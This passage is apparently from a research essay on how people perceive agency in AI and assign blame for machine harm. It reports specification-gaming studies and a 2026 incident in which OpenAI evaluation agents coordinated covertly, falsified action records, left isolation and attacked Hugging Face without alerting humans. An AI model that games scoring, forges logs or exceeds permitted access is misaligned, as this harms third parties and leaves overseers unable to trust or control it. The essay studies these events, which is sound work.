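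The two studies from 2026 address some of these complaints. They count cheating across thousands of attempts instead of picking out striking cases, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues state rival predictions before comparing them with the results. Both studies also make a weaker claim, because specification gaming need not be covert.

Prompting is still a problem. In one of the eight settings, the researchers tell the model that a particular wrong answer will score highest, and count it as gaming if the model picks that answer. This could reasonably be read as a hint about what they want. In another, the model's code has to pass a set of tests that includes a wrong one. A model that passes them all has arguably followed its instructions. These two settings had some of the highest rates of gaming. The language has not become much more careful either. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive"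 when their evidence is that it tends to recur.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and each had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The company meant them to work alone and without the internet. Many of them found ways to communicate and go online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

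The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

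The main board began when an agent with an impossible task asked others for help. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents' motive is the best evidence that they were pursuing a goal. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and believed that a scorer would check how they got each flag. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts.

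Someone who knew the real scoring rule, but not what the agents believed about it, would have predicted that they would submit their flags and stop. To predict the attack, that person would have needed to take Dennett's intentional stance and ask what a rational system would do if it wanted a passing score and was wrong about the scorer. Treating the behaviour as a mere bug would probably not have predicted the attack as well.

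She would still have made some mistakes if she had assumed that each agent wanted only its own passing score. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that others could learn from the results. OpenAI had trained models to work together on other tasks and thinks this behaviour spread. If so, the agents applied a habit of cooperation to a task where it didn't belong, and used it to pursue a goal.

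The incident was also a rough test of what happens after a fix. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service that agents were using to leave messages, which wiped an earlier message board. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages through it. That looks like equifinality, or reaching the same goal by a different route, but the agents on the new board were fresh runs that couldn't read the old messages. A tendency in the models had survived, rather than a plan. With tens of thousands of agents at work, one was also likely to find a gap and the others to copy it.

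Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. A few refused to take part. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one.

METR's findings have limits. The researchers had six days and about 1,300 mostly very long transcripts, so they relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse most of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the agents' motives, and METR had no time to check those classifications closely.

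Reward hacking during training probably encouraged the later cheating. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its models had sometimes been rewarded in training after using unintended methods. In one case, an agent told to recreate a program broke in to copy the original and received the reward for success.

### Who noticed, and when

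OpenAI was slow to recognise what its own agents were doing. In late May, a team there saw an agent using a message board. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found agents using one but decided the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. According to the timeline in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been affected too. A new alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, and the next day OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers. It said so publicly on 21 July.

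The leaders didn't know about the board, but the staff on duty in June did, so their failure was closer to not being alarmed by it. OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face, by contrast, recognised an agent without knowing whose it was. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, quotes the company's description of many thousands of actions spread over a swarm of short-lived computing environments. Those records contained no face or body, but the company was looking for an intruder and said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. People who have learned to expect such an agent can evidently recognise one from its logged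 actions.

### Rogue, obedient or badly locked up

Cameron wrote that the agent "went rogue" and "ran amok". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward disagreed, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" as a description of behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not as a claim that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

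Woodward is right that nothing suggests the agents hated Hugging Face or wanted to be free. But they went beyond their instructions, which told them to use only one particular weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the AI was in some sense only following orders, but still calls it a misaligned AI going rogue. Hobbhahn's description fits the evidence best, though "rogue" is a poor word if most readers imagine a rebellion.

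A third group blamed weak security. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes a researcher as saying that "the front door was left open" on some of the accounts the agents reached. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that journalists uncritically accepted the industry's story about how powerful they were. He rightly notes that METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't allow it to assess the company's safeguards. But he also says the agents coordinated because they had been told to, whereas METR found that OpenAI meant them to be isolated.

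Weak restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why they looked for a scorer. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Later tests suggest that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT.

Wording may affect what readers expect next, as it did when people read that a stock index had "climbed". Readers told that an agent "went rogue" might expect it to find another way out after the flaw is repaired, while readers told that a door was left unlocked might think the repair is enough. Researchers could test this by describing the same incident both ways and asking readers what the agent would do after the repair.

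### Reading other agents' mail

Investigators could see the coordination because the agents had written messages asking for help, assigning jobs, passing on notes when their time was running out and telling one another to wait. METR could match messages to the agents that sent them, and could often read why an agent had sent one. The pricing programs exchanged no messages, so economists had only their prices as evidence.

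Written messages can also make agents seem more human than the evidence warrants. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which is hard to read without picturing someone excited. The message shows that the agent had found the board and treated it as important, but not that it felt anything. METR noticed a related problem in its own analysis, where GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

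Investigators also can't count on such records being accurate. The agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions because they thought the scorer would read it. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. The agents showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, so METR could still read why they had falsified the entries.

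## What changed when AI systems began to hold conversations?

Like a video feed, a chatbot has no face or body, but it answers in sentences, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave millions of people their first long conversations with software. If language makes people see an agent, they should have started to see more agency in AI around then.

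### Words from a machine

Macrine pointed out that fluent conversation used to come only from living people. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note that Descartes thought that using words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought. They propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text that only resembles what minds produce, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud.

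Several features of a chatbot's text encourage people to treat it as human. It calls itself "I" and uses phrases such as "I think" and "I understand", which *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists among these cues. It takes turns, and each reply is about what the user has just written. A feed also responds to its viewer, but the viewer has to guess what it is responding to, while a chatbot often repeats the user's own words. A chatbot can also give reasons for an answer, as a person can for a choice. The grammar of "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" also puts the program where a speaker would normally be.

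ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, looked for keywords and turned statements into questions. It might respond to "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user had been unhappy. Some users read understanding and empathy into even these simple replies, a response now known as the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but lasts with modern chatbots. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression can last longer without being any better justified.

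In the 1990s, experiments known as Computers Are Social Actors found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know that nobody is there. For example, people evaluated a computer more kindly when they typed their evaluation on that same computer. The effect may depend on novelty, though. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent replication with ordinary desktop computers that found narrower effects than the originals. If novelty matters, chatbots may also seem less like agents as people get used to them.

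Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that adding human-like cues to a text-based chatbot has, on average, a small positive effect on users' social responses, including rapport and trust. But someone can be friendlier towards a chatbot without thinking that it pursues goals, so this result provides little evidence about whether users see the chatbot as an agent.

### Before and after ChatGPT

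Testing whether perceived agency rose requires asking people the same questions before and after ChatGPT's release. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, did this in a survey that began in 2021 and uses samples chosen to match the US population. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compares the 2021 answers with those from 1,169 adults in April and May 2023. Only nine of 93 comparisons showed a significant change, but one was an increase in how much mind people saw in existing AI.

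The survey in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) had people rate how far AI can think analytically, be rational, experience emotions and have feelings. The first two ratings are closer to agency and the last two to feeling, so the average mixes the two. All four ratings rose, but people were no more inclined than before to say that AI has intentions or that computers have minds of their own, which were the questions closest to whether AI pursues goals.

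The increase may not have lasted. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average of the four ratings was about 45.5 in 2021, 48.6 in 2023 and 45.6 in late 2024. The first two averages, calculated here from the separate ratings, are weighted to match the population. The third isn't, so small differences between it and the other two mean little. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), who advise caution about trends, report the third figure in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. The share of people who thought that sentient AI already existed was 20% in 2023 and 17% in late 2024.

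Only 29% of the 2024 sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, so most were not judging AI from conversation. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In this group, 64% had talked to an AI, yet their average rating for mind was five points lower. The two groups also differed in education, religion and much else, so this doesn't show that conversation makes people see less mind in AI. But the gap between the samples was larger than any change between the waves, so a researcher who switched from one kind of sample to the other could mistake the difference for a trend.

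A second series points the other way. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about a thousand Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…", and collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common compared AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine. To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit in place of "AI":

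score = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

Comparing AI to a teacher gives a score above zero, which the researchers counted as human-like, because "He is a teacher" is a more natural sentence than "It is a teacher". Comparing AI to a calculator gives a score below zero.

Human-like metaphors became 34% more common over the period. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The metaphors also became 41% warmer, measured by how close their wording was to words such as "friendly", but implied 8% less competence.

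The trend is real, but it began six months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what the release changed. It also tracks human-likeness, which isn't the same as agency. A company pursues profit, but people usually call it "it", and it would score as less human-like than a friend with no particular goal. Since perceived warmth rose while perceived competence fell, people may have come to see AI as friendlier but no more purposeful. The participants also came from Prolific, so they probably had more experience with chatbots than the general public.

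A single survey can't settle how people's views changed when AI systems began to hold conversations. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming reported in 2024 that about two thirds of 300 Americans gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences. In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 10% said that ChatGPT was sentient. The first study let people express a slight suspicion on a scale, while the second asked for a belief, so the gap reflects the questions more than any change in opinion. Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more attributed more experience to it, but they may have used it more because they already saw a mind in it.

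So people probably thought AI was better at reasoning in 2023 than in 2021, and talked about it in more human terms by 2024. There is no good evidence that they became more likely to think it has goals. The published figures stop in late 2024, well before agents such as Muse began running errands for millions of people. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) says the institute ran another wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.

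### The car that outscored the chatbots

If conversation were the main reason people see agency in AI, chatbots should score higher than systems that don't converse. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, tested a wide enough range of systems to check. They asked 975 American adults about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant and a corporation. Each participant saw a picture and a two-sentence description of 13 of them and rated each on four qualities:

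- **Agency:** how far it can make plans, work towards goals and control itself.
- **Experience:** how far it can feel pain and pleasure.
- **Moral agency:** how wrong it would be for it to harm someone, and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome.
- **Moral patiency:** how wrong it would be to harm it, and how much moral concern it deserves.

The table shows the AI systems with the lowest and highest average ratings, out of 100.

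| Quality | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (22) | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy (39) | 94 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner (5) | Jennie (17) | 97 |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23) | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car (55) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba (18) | Jennie (36) | 95 |

The chatbots ranked in the middle of the AI systems for agency. People rated ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa slightly lower than AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go but doesn't use language. Alexa and Siri, which talk aloud, scored lower still. Cicero negotiates in words, but AlphaZero's rating suggests that people were responding mainly to skill at strategy. People rated ChatGPT no differently from a rock for experience.

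A face and body didn't raise agency scores either. Jennie has fur, moves and responds to touch, and people thought it was the most capable of feeling and the least capable of planning. These features may therefore suggest feelings more than goals, at least in a puppy. The corporation has no body, but it scored far higher for agency than any of the AI systems, which fits the earlier finding that people readily attribute intentions to companies.

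The self-driving car was rated highest for moral agency of any AI system, about level with a chimpanzee, even though it has no conversational role, so conversation alone can't explain the ratings. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking of the harm a car can do in a crash. Conversation may still contribute, since the next three systems, Wysa, Replika and a humanoid robot called Sophia, all hold conversations. But moral agency is a poor guide to whether people see a goal in something, because Cicero had the highest rating for agency and one of the lowest for moral agency.

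Participants only read descriptions of the systems and didn't use them. They read that Cicero could "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies", so they didn't have to notice this for themselves. Seeing a chatbot's words may affect people more than reading about them. Ladak and colleagues describe another experiment in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its answers to three short prompts.

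People who talk to a chatbot every day may also see it differently depending on what they use it for. In a survey of regular users, *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that Replika users rated their chatbot much higher for sentience than ChatGPT users did (5.43 against 2.14, or about 1.1 standard deviations). The two groups gave similar ratings for moral agency, at 5.04 and 4.77. Both chatbots hold conversations, so conversation alone doesn't explain the difference in sentience ratings. Replika is designed to provide emotional support, and people inclined to see feelings in a machine may be more likely to choose it.

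Pauketat and Manoli (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in the AI, but autonomy did more to make them feel threatened. People also inferred autonomy from sentience more readily than the reverse. They may therefore assume that a chatbot that seems to have feelings can also act on its own, but be unlikely to see a mind in a program that works alone in the background.

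### Competence without conversation

People may also attribute agency to software that does its job well, even if it doesn't hold conversations. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a translation tool with no face, voice or personality. The 306 participants read English texts that the tool had supposedly translated into Chinese and back, and rated how well it could understand the context, anticipate what came next, and plan and choose the best translation. Average ratings in the four groups ranged from 5.7 to 6.8 out of 10, which is high for a tool that only produces text.

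People who thought the tool was more intelligent also rated it higher on human-like agency. The link was strong (a standardised coefficient of 0.65, where 1 would be close to a perfect match), but partly because the two measures overlapped. One of the four items meant to measure human-like agency was how smart the tool seemed. Another was how well it understood context, which is hard to separate from how well it translated.

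In their study of a Reddit assistant, the same researchers separated intelligence from human-likeness more clearly. In July 2026 they showed 270 Reddit users a discussion about vaccines beside a panel in which an "AI Assistant" either only summarised the post or also tagged its topic and checked its facts. They measured intelligence with pairs of words such as "incompetent" and "competent", and human-likeness with statements such as "The AI assistant feels like a person". The two ratings were still correlated, but more weakly (0.39). The average rating for human-likeness was only 2.6 out of 7, so even people who were impressed by the assistant mostly didn't see it as a person.

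That study also tested whether giving reasons for the assistant's output made it seem more intelligent or more like a person. Half the participants were given an explanation headed "Why this analysis", but it didn't reliably do either. A quarter of those participants later said they hadn't seen an explanation, which would have weakened any effect. Reasons may also matter more when a chatbot gives them in answer to a question than when they appear in a panel unprompted.

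Neither study shows that competence causes people to see agency, because participants rated competence and agency at the same time. But the studies suggest that people can attribute planning to a tool that doesn't converse if someone asks them about it.

### The character and the objective

A chatbot presents users with a character, an "I" that apologises, gives advice and remembers the name of a user's dog. A training process made replies of this kind more likely, perhaps because earlier users rated them highly. Users might focus so much on the character that they wonder whether it likes them but never ask what its training rewarded. If so, conversation would make people see more agency in AI, but they would be just as likely to miss the optimizer that shaped the character.

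The researchers in these studies didn't ask people what a chatbot's objective was, so the studies don't test the idea. The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected offer weak evidence, since participants were asked how AI works and not what it is for. About 2% of the metaphors compared AI to an animal, and one participant wrote that it was like training a dog, where "you show it how to do something and reward it for doing good things". Another 4% compared it to a child who learns. Some people therefore think of training without being prompted, but they picture a pupil being taught, and the common metaphors don't include a business tuning a product to keep its customers.

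In ratings of groups, people who saw more mind in a student club saw less in its members. Similarly, people who see more mind in a chatbot might see less purpose in whatever produced it. But most people don't seem to see much of a character in a chatbot. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling as a rock, and such a faint character may not distract anyone from what produced it. The idea is more plausible for devoted users of companion chatbots, who do see a character.

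A character could even make people more alert to an AI system's objective. Most people have met a friendly salesman and know why he is friendly, but few have learned to suspect that a list might also serve an objective.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Suppose an online shop trains a system to recommend whichever kettles earn the shop the most commission, and every product page states the commission. One group of shoppers would get the recommendations as a plain list. A second would get the same kettles in the same order from a chatty assistant with a name, and a third from a chat window that answers in impersonal sentences. The researchers would ask everyone to explain in their own words what decided the order and to predict which of two new kettles the system would recommend.

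If the character keeps people from noticing the objective, shoppers who met the named assistant should mention commission less often than the others and make worse predictions. If both chat groups did worse than the group with the list, conversation itself would be the distraction, with or without a character. If the named assistant reminded people of a salesman, the shoppers who met it should make the best predictions.

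A simpler study could ask the same people what their video feed and their chatbot are each trying to do. Many feed users already say that the company wants their attention. Participants might give that answer for the feed but say that the chatbot is trying to help them, even when its maker also rewarded longer use. That result would be the first direct sign that a conversational interface can hide an objective that a silent one doesn't.

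## Whom do people blame when an algorithm or a robot does harm?

Someone who thinks a machine is trying to help may blame it less when it does harm. Blame could therefore show how people see a machine, but studies of blame often combine judgements that can vary independently.

Suppose a company buys a program to rate job applicants, and the program rates women lower than equally qualified men. Someone could reasonably think that the program kept women out, that it didn't mean to, that the manager who bought it deserves the blame, and that the company should pay compensation. These are judgements about cause, intention, blame and legal liability, respectively. Researchers also ask people how wrong the act was or how angry it makes them, and those answers can differ too.

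### Two pictures of the same robot

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) describes an experiment in which 633 people read about a runaway train in a coal mine. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill the four miners on board. If it switches to a side track, they will live, but it will kill a miner working there. Depending on the version, a repairman, a repair robot or an AI that watches through surveillance cameras decides whether to switch the train. Everyone who read about the robot got the same text, but some saw a picture of a mechanical robot and others a humanoid one.

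Participants then used a slider to show how much blame the decision-maker deserved. When the story described the choice neutrally, they gave the repairman 48 points on average for switching the train and 28 for leaving it alone. They blamed the mechanical robot less for switching the train (24) than for leaving it alone (31). The humanoid robot got about 10 points more for switching, so people treated it more like the repairman.

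The results are shaky evidence that a picture changed a moral judgement. The direct comparison between the two robots wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). A second experiment with 941 people did not replicate the pattern. The pattern reappeared in a third experiment with 423 people, but it was weaker.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that a human-like body makes people judge a machine as they would a person. The AI had no limbs or face, but the pattern of blame for it resembled the pattern for the repairman. Malle and Scheutz suspect that people had different reasons in the two cases, since few have a clear picture of what "an AI" is.

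About a third of the participants in the first experiment said it made no sense to blame a machine, and many of them set the slider to zero. These zeros can make averages misleading. If a third of people give a robot 0 and the rest give it 45, the average is 30, although nobody chose 30. In one part of the experiment, people seemed to blame the mechanical robot less than the man, but the gap disappeared when the researchers left out those who rejected the question.

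### Discrimination without malice

The best evidence that people judge algorithms less harshly than humans comes from eight studies by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023). In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first round of screening gave women lower ratings. Some read that a human recruiter had done the screening, and others read that a self-learning algorithm with a name but no body had done it.

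In the main test of outrage, people rated how angry, outraged and disgusted the discrimination made them. The average rating was 73 out of 100 when the recruiter discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. Bigman and colleagues call this difference the algorithmic outrage deficit. The table gives its size in that test, in five replications and among technology workers in Norway.

| Participants | Discrimination by | Outrage deficit, in standard deviations |
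|---|---|---|
| 804 | Gender | 0.42 |
| 122 | Race | 0.80 |
| 241 | Age | 0.34 |
| 241 | Gender | 0.46 |
| 1,503 | Gender | 0.26 |
| 240 | Race | 0.39 |
| 206 (Norway) | Gender | 0.34 |

The largest sample, which roughly matched the British population, gave the smallest gap, and the smallest sample gave the largest. The true gap is therefore probably closer to 0.3 than to 0.8.

Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged by the algorithm because they see less prejudice behind its actions. Participants rated the recruiter's prejudice at 75 and the algorithm's at 59, and the gap in outrage disappeared once the researchers controlled for this difference. In another study, the researchers varied the perceived prejudice by changing how they described the algorithm's programmers. When the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, participants were as outraged as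 they were at a human recruiter (5.8 out of 7 for both). When the company was run by women and paid the sexes equally, outrage fell to 5.0. People evidently consider a system's makers when they know something about them, though some participants may simply have been angry at the sexist company.

One result doesn't fit the explanation well. Bigman and colleagues told some people that the algorithm was like a human with its own tastes, and others that it was a tool. The first group saw more prejudice in it (60 against 46), but the groups were equally outraged. The researchers suggest that human-like descriptions also make people more forgiving, which would cancel out the effect of the extra perceived prejudice.

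The algorithm's scores for prejudice were lower, but still surprisingly high. They averaged 59 on questions that included whether it "dislikes women", which doesn't suggest that people saw only a neutral calculation. Perhaps people thought it disliked women, which would be over-detection, or perhaps they agreed that it was sexist because its ratings were sexist. The outrage deficit was larger among Norwegian workers who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance of AI doesn't explain it.

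### What the company gets away with

People may also hold a company less responsible when its algorithm discriminates than when its employee does. In the last of the eight studies, 225 men judged a lawsuit by the rejected women. Support for holding the company liable averaged 67 out of 100 when a recruiter had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had, a gap of 0.61 standard deviations. But the researchers had told the men that such a claim requires proof of intentional prejudice. Someone who thinks an algorithm can't be prejudiced has some reason to find that claim weaker, so the gap might be smaller for a claim that doesn't depend on intent.

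Using an algorithm did not help the company when Bigman and colleagues asked about anger at the company itself. Before participants heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (24) than at one that used a human recruiter (11). After they heard of it, the figures were 65 and 60, which is not a significant difference. Discrimination by the algorithm added less anger than discrimination by the recruiter, but the anger started from a higher level.

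Outrage also differs from willingness to act. In *When AI is sexist*, Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) gave people in Türkiye and the United States invented news reports of discrimination by AI systems or by human experts. In both countries, people thought discrimination by AI was less of a threat to women than discrimination by human experts, but they were just as willing to protest, donate or sign a petition. However, neither report made people more willing to act than an article on an unrelated topic did, so the study doesn't show that AI discrimination moves people as much as human discrimination does.

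### Harsher on the machine

*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports the opposite. Across four studies, 1,252 people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the second team is unlikely to have misunderstood the first. The newer paper is a conference poster whose short abstract doesn't describe the scenarios, so it is hard to say what reversed the finding. The eight earlier studies deserve more weight because their methods can be inspected, but the poster's sample is too large to ignore.

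In an American survey experiment about jobs and unemployment, RAND's *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* found that people judged algorithms more harshly than humans for identical decisions and were more likely to think the algorithms unfair and prone to error. This is easier to reconcile with the outrage deficit, because Bigman and colleagues' participants also disliked the use of an algorithm before it had done anything wrong. People's answers reflect that dislike when they are asked whether a decision was fair. When they are asked how outrageous a proven act of sexism was, their answers also reflect the motive, and a human's motive looks worse.

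The kind of harm may matter too. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews two studies in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same harm. One explanation is that people can imagine making a human driver's mistake and so forgive it, but they can't put themselves in the place of a car. If so, people should blame humans less when harm looks accidental and machines less when it looks malicious. There are exceptions, however. In another experiment the paper describes, people blamed an AI and a human equally for parole decisions based on racist assumptions. City Journal's *Man Judging Machine* likewise reports that people mostly judge biased humans and biased machines "quite similarly".

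### Sharing out a hundred points

If people see more of a mind in an AI system, they may blame the system more and its makers less. Joo (2024) tested this in three studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, and the answers depended on how she asked the question.

In the first study, 180 people read about AI systems that had, for example, labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Each person divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

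In the second, Joo described an AI that had put the wrong people first in line for a vaccine. For some participants, she added that "he" was tall, 30 years old and had a dog. This made them see more mind in the AI and blame it more. But this time they rated each party's blame separately, from 1 to 7, and they didn't blame the company less.

In the third study, participants again divided 100% of the blame, this time for an AI showing violent videos to a small child. When Joo gave the AI a name and a guitar and said that it could make intentional decisions, its share of the blame rose and the company's fell. Both effects were small, and they were statistically significant only because Joo used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction.

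On a scale that must add up to 100%, a participant who blames the AI more has to blame someone else less, even if she doesn't want to let anyone off. Suppose she rates the company's blame at 7 out of 7 and the AI's at 2. As shares of the total, these are 78% and 22%. She then learns that the AI can make its own decisions, and raises its score to 4. She still gives the company a 7, but its share drops to 64%.

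This doesn't explain why the company's share of the blame fell rather than the programmer's. Joo suggests that a programmer's part in what an AI does is clearer than a company's, and so harder to explain away. The AI always got less blame than the humans did, and the company still got more than the AI.

### A robot called Jarvis

Stuart and Kneer's own experiment is useful because it compared a machine with a company as well as a human. They told 513 people that Jarvis had put a new fertiliser that pollutes groundwater on a potato field. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew or didn't know about the pollution. Either a dry season left many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed.

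People thought the act was equally wrong whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and they were about equally ready to say that Jarvis knew about the pollution, or wanted it. When they could say more cautiously that the robot "had information" about the pollution, they didn't prefer this to saying that it knew. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less.

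Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people want to find a human who can answer for it, and so play down the robot's guilt. That is plausible, but Stuart and Kneer asked only about the robot, so they couldn't check whether participants blamed the farming company that used it instead. The effect was only just significant when the robot knew of the risk, and not significant when it didn't.

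*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* similarly reports that people in the United States, Japan and Germany thought an act was about equally wrong whether a human or a robot pilot had done it, but held the robot less responsible. The difference in responsibility ratings was 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany.

Wording can change even the direction of such results. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments comparing actions with good and bad consequences. When the stories described what the robot was thinking, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed these descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people instead gave both robots and humans more praise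 for good consequences than blame for bad ones. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the descriptions may not explain the whole reversal. But a researcher who writes that a robot "knew" or "decided" is suggesting to participants part of the answer she wants to get from them.

### Does a body make any difference?

Most of these experiments can't show whether people blame a machine less because it has no body, since they compare the machine with a human, who differs from it in many other ways.

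| Study | What it compared |
|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz | An AI, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot and a human, all in pictures |
| Kawai and colleagues | A computer, a robot and a human, as opponents in a game |
| Bigman and colleagues | An algorithm and a human |
| Akay and colleagues | AI systems and humans |
| Stuart and Kneer | A robot, a company and a human, all in words |
| O'Reilly and colleagues | A robot and a human |
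| Joo | The same AI with and without human traits |

Only the first two compare a robot with a machine that isn't a robot. In the third of Malle and Scheutz's experiments, 45% of people who saw a picture of the AI refused to blame it, compared with 26% of those who saw either robot. This is the most direct sign that a body makes a machine easier to blame, but in the other two experiments, refusals didn't depend on the type of machine.

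Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, had people play a game for money against opponents that included a robot and a computer. Players then explained why they had won less than they expected, answering separate questions about cause and responsibility. Those who attributed more feeling to the robot held it more responsible, while those who attributed more planning ability to it were less likely to say that it had caused the loss. Neither link appeared when the opponent was a computer. How much mind people see in a machine may therefore matter more to blame for robots than for other machines, though these findings are correlations.

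Bigman's results and Stuart and Kneer's most likely differ because the two teams asked different questions. People judge a machine's act to be about as wrong as a human's, but they are less inclined to see a bad motive behind it and somewhat less inclined to call the machine blameworthy. Studies that measure outrage or blame will therefore tend to find a gap between machines and humans that studies of wrongness don't. Autonomy can't explain the difference, because both teams described a machine that worked things out for itself, and appearance can't either, because neither team showed a picture. Scale format explains much of the disagreement within Joo's results, but not why Surdel and colleagues found more sexism in algorithms.

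### California against OpenAI

Outside the laboratory, the machine's share of the blame may matter less than what its makers knew. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Boone (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he argues makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

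Bonta wrote that the models cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems that monitor them and carry out cyberattacks, and he uses this behaviour in his case against the company. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). A company that knows its models break into other people's computers has more reason to restrain them.

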